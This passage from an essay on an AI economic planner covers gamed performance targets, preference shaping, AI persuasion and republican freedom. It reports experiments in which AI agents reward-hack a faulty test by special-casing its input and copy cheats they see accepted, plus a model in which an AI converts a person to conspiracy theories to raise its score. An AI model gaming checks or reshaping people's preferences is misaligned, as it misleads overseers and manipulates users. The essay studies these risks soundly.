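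Reported waiting times in England fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

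Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Some trusts recorded a suspiciously high number of responses just under eight minutes and very few just over. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within the four-hour target, because time spent in the ambulance did not count. In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

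Other hospitals met a target honestly but did harm elsewhere. One eye department reached its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, like the nurse's unmeasured task. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Later research suggests that at least one of the targets did a lot of good. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of patients' departures just before the four-hour deadline to study the target's effects. They estimate that it cut affected patients' time in emergency departments by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent. The chance of dying within a year of a visit fell by less, from 9 to 8.7 percent, according to the Institute for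 Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more treatment and admitted more patients, presumably in some cases because admission ended the measured wait. In an earlier version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) found strong signs that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. So evidence of gaming doesn't prove that a target has failed. A cluster of cases just inside a deadline can mean that staff hurried, that they changed the records, or both. Finding out requires looking at what happened to the patients.

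### Accidental deaths and economic growth in official statistics

China introduced a similar target for accidental deaths in 2004. The central government gave each province ceilings for different kinds of accident, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a sharp break in the reported figures at the ceiling for every kind of accident, with far more provinces just below it than just above. Officials can make mines and roads safer, but they can't control accidents precisely enough to finish just under the limit so often, so the break suggests that they manipulated the numbers.

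The programme may have saved lives too. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. Fewer deaths in one year led to a lower ceiling in the next, so officials who were comfortably below the limit had a reason to exaggerate deaths. Fisman and Wang found no sign of this ratchet effect, perhaps because officials hoped to be promoted before the lower ceiling applied.

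Governments can falsify figures for the whole economy as well. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with the amount of light satellites see at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake this. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary gives the example of a government that reports 2 percent growth as 2.7 percent. Over 21 years, that would turn real growth of 52 percent into official growth of 75 percent.

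This method would mislead if light and output were related differently in autocracies for an innocent reason, such as a larger share of farming. Martinez allowed for many such differences and still found the gap. In a draft from April 2018, Martinez also reported that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have most to gain from exaggerating. But economists who let the relationship between light and output vary by country estimate markedly less manipulation, so the 35 percent figure is less certain than the general pattern.

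Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government spending, which outsiders can't check. It did not appear in international trade, where other countries keep their own records. He added that in a democracy a free press can investigate suspicious numbers and a legislature can demand an explanation.

### What better sensors would fix

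An AI planner could stop some of these practices. It could track ambulances directly instead of relying on the trust to report when they arrived. It could start the four-hour clock when the ambulance reached the hospital, and detect within days if response times began to cluster just below eight minutes. If sensors showed what a factory's machines could do, the planner wouldn't need to base targets on last year's output, and the director would have less reason to keep output down.

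Sensors wouldn't solve the nurse's problem, though. The planner could know exactly how long she spends with each patient and still not know whether she comforted them. If it rewarded time at the bedside, she could sit there and fill in her charts.

Cross-checks also work best when somebody else holds a second set of figures and has no reason to falsify them. An AI planner with authority over the whole economy might collect nearly all the figures itself. More of the figures would then be like those for public investment in Martinez's study, which are harder to check than those for trade.

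People also adapt to the checks. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. A statistician later applied a monitoring method to the old records and found that it would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept the deaths below the alarm threshold if he had known it. They suggest that inspectors use some randomness and reveal certain details of their methods only afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on.

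An AI planner could easily keep its standards secret to prevent gaming, but honest people then wouldn't know what it expects of them, and its decisions would be harder to challenge. Secrecy would also undermine the rule that protected the would-be baker, which let the planner close her shop only on published grounds. Constant monitoring would reduce the need for secrecy, but the planner would then be watching the baker all day.

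### AI managers

The planner might try to avoid these problems by putting AI systems in charge of hospitals and factories. But Parson thinks this would change the agency problem without ending it, because a separate AI manager would still know things that the planner doesn't. The manager might want to please its workers, or disagree with the planner about what social welfare is, and it could bargain with the planner on more equal terms than a human manager could.

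Parson's argument depends on the AI managers having aims of their own. Recent experiments suggest that AI agents can also game a target when they have nothing obvious to gain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were told not to write code that treated particular test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass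 it.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and showed them the work their teammates had submitted in the previous round, along with whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, before there was any work to see, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the tests. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

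Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that three of OpenAI's models could see:

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. So AI managers need not behave as the others did, and a planner's designers would have good reason to test how models behave before choosing one. They would have to test the managers together, since an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

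Detecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. When Vaid had an AI reviewer inspect the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheats copied them. They may have done so because the cheats worked when every honest attempt had failed. The "accepted" label also encouraged copying, which fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

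The agents weren't earning bonuses, and Vaid did not train them during the experiments. They may have learned to cheat earlier, in training that rewarded them for passing tests. If so, a planner couldn't stop the cheating by changing its managers' pay. It could at least avoid giving them quotas that nobody can honestly meet. In one experiment, agents who saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14 percent of the time.

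Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The agents' work had no label showing whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure after three rounds was 12 percent. But warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

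This result suggests a risk for a planner that would use thousands of AI managers and let them learn from each other's records. One hospital's trick for shortening its waiting list could reach all the others before anyone noticed that patients were worse off. But the experiments don't show how often this would happen. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used one model for about 80 percent of the agents, and included only programming problems with a faulty test. The habit also didn't always last, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

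Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn the others before then. Hidden tests are practical for software because somebody can work out the right answers in advance. Nobody can do that for a nursing home, so somebody with nothing to gain from a good score would have to visit unannounced and talk to the residents.

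## How steering people by price, data and persuasion narrows their choices

The night nurse with the $1 bonus stopped comforting her patients, although nobody told her to stop. An AI planner could get people to do a great deal this way without giving orders, and it would have more precise tools than a bonus.

### A different price for each person

Pigovian Max, the design that leaves markets running and adjusts their prices, could tax every tonne of fertilizer at the same rate, or it could work out a separate charge for each combination of buyer, seller and product. Parson sees real benefits in separate charges because they would let Max favour the poorer party to each sale and raise revenue without preventing any sales.

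But a planner that knew the most each buyer would pay could also set prices that stop people from buying. When everybody faces the same tax, those who care most about something can pay it and carry on. A woman whose weekly prayer meeting is worth $40 to her will still go if the state puts a $10 tax on attendance. A planner that knew each person's limit could charge her $41, and charge $6 to a neighbour whose limit was $5. Both would stay at home. Nobody would have forbidden anything, and because the tax would raise no money, it wouldn't show up in the accounts.

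A benevolent planner could arrive at such a charge in small steps. Parson begins with managers who make their workers miserable. Unhappy workers can't always find another job, so Max could treat their misery as an externality and charge the firm an "unhappy worker tax", which many people would support. But people also upset each other in many ways outside work, and Parson imagines an earnest planner then taxing the grumpy, the strange-looking, and people with secret vices or unpopular religious beliefs.

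The planner could price the prayer meetings the same way as the polluted river. If 200 villagers would each pay $5 to be rid of the meetings, then by that method the meetings do $1,000 of damage, and $1,000 is the correct Pigovian tax. The measurement is accurate, because the villagers do mind the meetings. To prevent the tax, somebody has to decide beforehand that disapproval doesn't count as damage. Parson would let Max serve only widely shared interests, which might stop a small faction from capturing Max but wouldn't help a worshipper whom nearly everyone dislikes.

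Markets also penalize people for their looks and beliefs, as Parson points out, and Max could reduce this. But an unpopular tenant can look for another landlord, and the would-be baker could try another bank, whereas the planner's charge would apply wherever they went.

Individual prices also give people a reason to trade secretly. If a poor man pays $4 for a concert ticket and a rich man would have to pay $40, both gain if the poor man sells his for $20. To suppress black markets, the planner would have to control ordinary resale and probably monitor gifts too, since a friend who is given a ticket today may return the favour next week. Parson concedes that shoppers would lose the "liberating anonymity" of the market. They would have almost no privacy from Max, although Max could keep their information from everyone else.

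A law could require that everyone pay the same price for the same product. Parson expects this to reduce accuracy only a little when products are alike, but society would lose a way to reduce inequality.

### Keeping incomes in a chosen pattern

Gifts and side deals cause trouble for any planner that wants to keep incomes in a particular pattern, such as equality. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no pattern can last unless somebody keeps interfering in people's lives. His example was the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain:

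1. Society starts with whatever distribution of money the reader considers just, for instance equal shares.
2. Chamberlain agrees with his team that he will receive 25 cents from every ticket. Over the season a million people gladly pay it, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has.
3. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and everybody else still has their original share. The new distribution is therefore just too.
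4. But the new distribution isn't equal. To keep it equal, society would have to stop fans from paying Chamberlain, or keep taking the money back.

The argument applies equally to distributions by need, effort or merit. It also applies to a planner that maximises a social welfare function with some aversion to inequality. After the season, such a planner could raise its score by moving money from Chamberlain to almost anyone else.

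Some philosophers deny the third step. Thomas Nagel objected that Nozick assumes people have an absolute right to pass on what they own, which believers in equality dispute. G. A. Cohen pointed out that the deal affects people who never agreed to it, such as children who will grow up among families much more powerful than their own.

The fourth step also makes the interference sound worse than it has to be. Parson compares Max's adjustments to the sales and value-added taxes that democracies already levy on voluntary exchanges, and concludes that the adjustments aren't impermissible in principle. With a 40 percent tax, Chamberlain keeps $150,000 and the fans are still free to buy tickets and see him play. Nozick's view that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour would condemn every modern state.

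This seems a good answer for ordinary taxes. But a planner that wanted exact equality would have to take the whole $250,000 and give every fan a quarter back, so the fans who chose to pay Chamberlain would have paid him nothing. A planner that also cared about basketball would leave him just enough to keep him playing, and if it could set individual prices, it would know how much that was. Democracies correct the distribution roughly, at rates anyone can look up in advance, and people have plenty of room to upset it again. A planner leaves them less room the more exactly it pursues its pattern.

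### Raising satisfaction by lowering hopes

A planner can also raise its score by preference shaping, which means changing what people want, whether on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing a target. Reported satisfaction makes this tempting, because people tend to judge their lives by comparing what they have with what they hoped for. A simple version of such a score, with a maximum of 10, is:

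satisfaction = 10 × (what she has ÷ what she hopes for)

A woman who earns $3,000 a month and hopes for $4,000 starts at 7.5.

| | Monthly income | Income she hopes for | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3,000 | $4,000 | 7.5 |
| The planner raises her income | $3,400 | $4,000 | 8.5 |
| The planner lowers her hopes instead | $3,000 | $3,200 | 9.4 |
| The planner lowers both | $2,700 | $2,700 | 10 |

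Raising her income by $400 a month costs that much, but lowering her hopes might cost almost nothing if it only meant no longer telling her about evening courses. In the last row, her score is perfect even though she is poorer than when she started.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit a person's circumstances. Jon Elster named his book on them *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster distinguished this from the Stoic practice of deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't notice that his wants have changed.

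Sen examined a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, because they were among the most deprived people in Indian society. They had probably learned not to regard their own health as something to complain about.

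Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water but didn't protest about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. The programme may well have lowered their reported satisfaction, and by that measure it would count as harmful.

Adapting isn't always a loss. A runner who loses the use of his legs and comes to love coaching has also adapted, and it would be insulting for a planner to dismiss his new ambition as sour grapes. Elster's distinction might separate his case from the fox's, but applying it requires information about how his wants changed, which a satisfaction score doesn't include.

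### When an AI can change the standard that judges it

A planner could shape people's preferences without being told to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions can change how a person evaluates those same actions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step on.

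The AI converts Bob to conspiracy theories only because it adds up his approval at each moment, and he approves more once converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases where only one change of preferences is possible and it can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which scores well at once and disappoints people later. An economy-wide planner could hardly be short-sighted, since schools and sea walls take decades to repay their cost.

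Designers could use Bob's original opinions as the standard instead. That protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one and convert him back if he ever recovers. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that went by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

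Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious one allows only actions that every possible version of the person would prefer to being left alone, which in Bob's case means the AI does nothing.

We can't tell from the numbers whether influence is good or bad. Bob's scores would also fit a child who hates her first violin lessons and then comes to love playing. A planner also can't avoid influencing people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences as they choose. For example, patients like a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, so a planner could change their answer just by asking the question.

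*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests a better standard than satisfaction. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from flourishing through an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and can still revise. The child could meet this standard if she is free to give up the violin. It would be harder to apply to adults who got most of their information from the planner.

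### How persuasive AI is

In experiments, AI has changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could persuade British participants on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. In text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

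The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at spotting a persuader's false claims.

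These effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with an older model, GPT-4o, remained after one month. A planner could repeat its message, so fading wouldn't be much of a safeguard by itself.

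AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points across two studies with 14,779 participants. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized. A planner might therefore get people to act without changing their views.

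Shopping may be even easier to influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people in which the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4 to 61.1 percent, depending on the condition. Picking at random would have given 20 percent. But few people care deeply about which of several books they buy, so persuasion may not work as well on a choice of career.

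Most of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to have a particular conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by recruiting 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

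| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Even users who encountered it changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. Some users also noticed the slant, and on average those with the slanted version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

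This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a nation's opinions by altering a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about an AI planner. Universal basic income seldom comes up in conversation, whereas people would have reason to talk to a planner's assistants about jobs and spending all the time. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Annoyed users can also leave a chatbot for a rival, but an economy-wide planner would have no rival.

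None of these experiments tested whether AI can lower people's hopes for their lives, which would raise the satisfaction score. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that AI's influence on aspirations deserves particular attention because it is more potent and less public than that of films or advertisements. Many people will complain about an advertisement that tells girls not to become engineers because everyone can see it, but if an assistant gently discourages girls one at a time, each may think the advice was specific to her.

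### Regret, addiction and Mill's objection

Many people would welcome some steering. About two thirds of American smokers, for example, say they want to quit. Kanwal and Tran describe a common pattern in which people plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller, immediate one when the moment comes. They also point out that public health workers treat smoking and drug use as legitimate targets for intervention, because misinformation and addiction help produce the desire. Many businesses profit from people's lapses, so a planner that didn't steer people would often leave them to be manipulated by someone else.

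Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for their own good. Parson's proposal to charge a drinker more for another drink is a mild version, because the drinker can still buy it. There is some evidence that people like the results of such policies. In 2005 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that higher cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada made people likely to smoke report being happier.

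John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill would stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge were only risky and the man knew it, Mill would let him cross.

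Mill saw that a government could use prices to get around this rule. He wrote that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it, since every price increase is a prohibition for people who can't afford the new price. He did accept taxing alcohol to raise revenue. His objection is stronger against prices set for each person, because a planner that knew the most each person would pay could price the rich out of another drink too.

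Technology has weakened one of Mill's reasons for letting people make their own choices. He thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than society does, but a planner with enough data might predict a drinker's relapse before he felt any temptation. Mill's other main reason, that judgment is like a muscle and grows only with use, doesn't depend on who has better information. The drinker gets little practice at stopping if the planner always makes drinks too expensive for him when he is about to relapse.

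Addiction is the hardest case for Mill because an addict may already be acting against his own judgment. Asking him in advance whether he wants to be steered would answer much of Mill's objection. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people authorize to align their actions with their own higher goals from goals that someone else sets for them.

An experiment in the Philippines shows how guidance can work when people authorize it. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account, and those who opened one would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, but only 11 percent of those offered an account opened one. A planner that maximized life expectancy would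 gain most by enrolling the smokers who declined, which Mill would object to.

People also give consent at a particular moment, and they may later change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can't obey both instructions. Asking which choice she will be glad of afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because the assistant can influence her answer. If its training rewarded her satisfaction, the easiest way to satisfy her might be to soothe her worries about her health. Alice would then be happy with the burgers and grateful to the assistant, but her gratitude wouldn't be evidence that it had done her any good.

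## Whether being ruled well is still a loss of freedom

Suppose the planner avoids all of these faults. Its score measures welfare accurately, it manipulates nobody, and it rarely interferes with anyone. Alice eats what she likes and the baker keeps her shop. If people still have a complaint, it must be about who is in charge.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent decades developing such a complaint. He belongs to a school of "republican" thinkers, who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome. Pettit recounts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans regarded a slave as unfree however much latitude his master allowed. A slave with a kindly master might go years without receiving an order. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be free all that time. That seems plainly wrong, because he does as he likes only with his master's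 permission.

Pettit gives a modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she wants at election time. The worker can speak, but only as long as the employer allows it.

Pettit calls such dependence domination, and the baker suffered it when the planner could close her shop at will. Pettit counts removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving the person about it as interference. Someone can interfere at will when nothing checks their power to do so, even if they never use it capriciously, so a master whose kindness is perfectly predictable still dominates his slave.

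Republican theorists accept some kinds of interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks. When the bank in the Philippines kept the savings of smokers who failed their nicotine test, it interfered with them but didn't dominate them, because they had chosen the terms.

Pettit also accepts that some unchecked power is trivial. He thinks unchecked power clearly wrongs a person when it extends to the "basic liberties", the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to make. An AI planner with authority over a whole economy could interfere in most of these choices. If nothing checks the planner, the people under it are in the slave's position even if it chooses not to interfere.

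All governments tax people and put some of them in prison, so Pettit has to explain how any government could avoid dominating its citizens. He considers three powers that it might have:

- It could stop people from leaving.
- It could treat people differently when their cases are alike.
- It could impose whatever laws it liked, as long as they applied to everyone.

A constitution with independent courts can remove the first two powers. To limit the third, citizens need elections and ways to contest decisions in court, in the media and through public protest.

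A planner that could charge one worshipper $41 and her neighbour $6 would have the second power, even if it had always charged everyone the same. A law requiring equal prices would remove that power. The third power would remain as long as citizens had no control over the objective function or the rules the planner derived from it.

Pettit judges whether citizens have enough control by asking whether people who lose out from a decision can put it down to tough luck. Suppose a government builds a prison near someone's home. If she shares equally in a good system of popular control, she has reason to think the decision was not necessarily a sign of hostility or indifference towards her. An impartial planner seems to pass half of this test fairly easily, because it has no grudge against her village and no relatives elsewhere to favour. But Pettit also wants the decision to come from a system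 that she and her neighbours control together. Under the planner they would lack that control, and their bad luck would be that a ruler had decided against them.

### Whether an AI can be a master

The obvious reply is that a master has interests of his own, such as a palace or a job for his son, and an AI planner might have none. Albania's prime minister relied on this hope in September 2025, when he gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described.

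Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI's good intentions would not preserve the freedom of the people it ruled. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow says that power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason". The ruler must listen to people's arguments, and people must be able to stop the ruler when its own arguments fail to convince them. A planner that consulted everybody but could then do whatever it calculated was best would meet only the first requirement.

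Sparrow writes about superintelligence, which he assumes nobody could restrain. An ordinary AI planner might be much easier to switch off. His argument applies to such a planner only if citizens lack the legal or practical power to switch it off, and in that case it could dominate them without being especially clever.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same republican ideas. They point out that somebody has to interpret the law. If it lets the police search anyone who arouses "reasonable suspicion", an officer has a good deal of power over a passer-by, even in a well-run democracy. An automated system would apply the same criteria to everyone. It has no moods, and nobody needs to flatter it. Sparks and Jayaram also argue that it can't dominate anyone because it has no will.

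Sparks and Jayaram recognise that a system might just transmit the will of the people who made it. If a bank writes an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers are still in the bank's power. So they set conditions. The people's representatives should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should rely only on factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

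This argument works well for automatic speeding fines but less well for a planner that maximises a score. A driver who knows the speed limit can predict when she will be fined. The baker couldn't predict whether the planner would close her shop next month, even if its objective function were public and permanent, because the decision would depend on flour, transport and the plans of a million other people. Sparks and Jayaram quote the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, who says one benefit of public rules is that people "know exactly where they stand". A fixed formula doesn't provide that benefit when the decisions it produces are open-ended.

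The claim that machines have no will is also weaker for an AI planner than for a traffic camera. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He distinguishes agents that work out a new plan for each situation, such as a town council, from agents that choose among ready-made plans, such as lifeguards with a drill for each emergency. Both kinds can dominate people, as the lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI planner that devises new ways to raise its score seems to be an agent by this definition, whether or not it is conscious. Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that their argument about blame would fail for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, though they consider such a system remote from their concerns.

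Someone could still argue that having a will takes more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a dispute over whether structures and norms can dominate people when no agent does. One of its examples is a warehouse where an algorithm sets the workload and cuts the hours of anyone who falls behind, and the workers have nobody to argue with. Pettit would look for managers who could change the algorithm, and a warehouse has such managers. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* also follows Pettit's account and argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate people because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on those systems.

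Whether a national AI planner dominates people may depend on who can alter it. If a ministry or a company can rewrite its objective function, that body has the master's power and the planner is its instrument. If nobody can, and the planner isn't itself an agent, it is hard to identify a master under Pettit's theory. People would live as if under ancient laws that no one could repeal. They might then have no grounds to complain of domination, but they would still have lost self-determination.

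Designers might try to answer the argument by building a planner that could never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this isn't enough if the planner would still be able to harm people. He would be satisfied only if its design made acting against people's interests impossible, and he doubts that a system with such limits would really be an agent. Luck replies that you are presumably unable to want to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. That seems right, but Sparrow also raises a different problem with hardwired goodwill. The machine's fixed idea of people's interests may come to differ from their own, and the feature meant to protect them would then keep the planner from changing.

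### Critics of the domination view

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery. In his view, people object to being somebody's inferior. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025), he calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other worries, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy.

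The two views disagree about a marriage like the one in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny, this power makes Nora inferior to Torvald only if the two of them register it in some way, such as when he uses or welcomes it or she fears it. A husband who regretted his legal power and never used it might then not subordinate his wife. Pettit says she would still need the law to change. Pettit's position seems stronger, since Nora has a reason to want her own legal rights even if she is sure of Torvald's character.

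Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can stand in relations of superiority and inferiority, so an AI planner could never be anyone's superior. His view explains why rule by a machine might feel less humiliating than rule by a neighbour, and Sparks and Jayaram use it to argue for automation. If forty engineers controlled the planner, everybody else might have a complaint against them. That complaint would disappear if the engineers lost their passwords, yet nobody would have gained any say over the economy. This suggests that hierarchy is only part of what people stand to lose.

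Other critics argue that non-domination is too demanding. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that it counts barely felt constraints as sources of unfreedom, according to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. Another problem is that the students in a lecture could always join together and drive the professor out of the room, so they may seem to dominate the professor. If any group that could form counts as dominating, everyone is always dominated and there is no point in complaining about it.

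Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the same puzzle arises for democracy. To avoid domination by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it, but then they are also strong enough to crush any individual. If so, citizens can only choose between masters, and a defender of the AI planner could argue that a benevolent machine is a better master than the people.

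Pettit replies that a power someone has differs from a power someone might come to have. The students have no plan for expelling the professor, and none of them can count on the others to join in, so no existing agent has the power to do it, though such an agent could form. He says the same of voters, who have a procedure for removing a government but not for picking on one citizen, much as drivers can all keep to the right without being able to organise an attack on cyclists.

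This reply works better for the lecture hall than for a country, where majorities have found ways to persecute people through ordinary elections. But it still shows that the critics' defence fits the planner poorly. The planner already exists, so nobody has to imagine it coming together by chance, and it can use its access to every payroll and price without anyone's cooperation.

Luck accepts most of Sparrow's argument but asks whether domination is always bad. He notes that the argument would also apply to God, whom people can't vote out, and many people who value freedom would still like God to exist. He then imagines a future in which AI has made humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to destroy every alien civilization that might one day threaten them. In one version, the AI can't act against human interests, so the massacre goes ahead. In another, the AI stops it. The second future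 is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows a ruler who interferes only when it is right to. Parents have this kind of power over small children, and taking it away would do the children more harm than good.

The example gives a strong reason to let something stop a massacre, but much less reason to let a planner run the economy of a country that threatens nobody. Luck also doesn't deny that people in the second future are less free. He denies only that this is always a reason to reject that future. So he and Sparrow could agree that people lose freedom when an AI rules them well, but disagree about when that loss is worth accepting.

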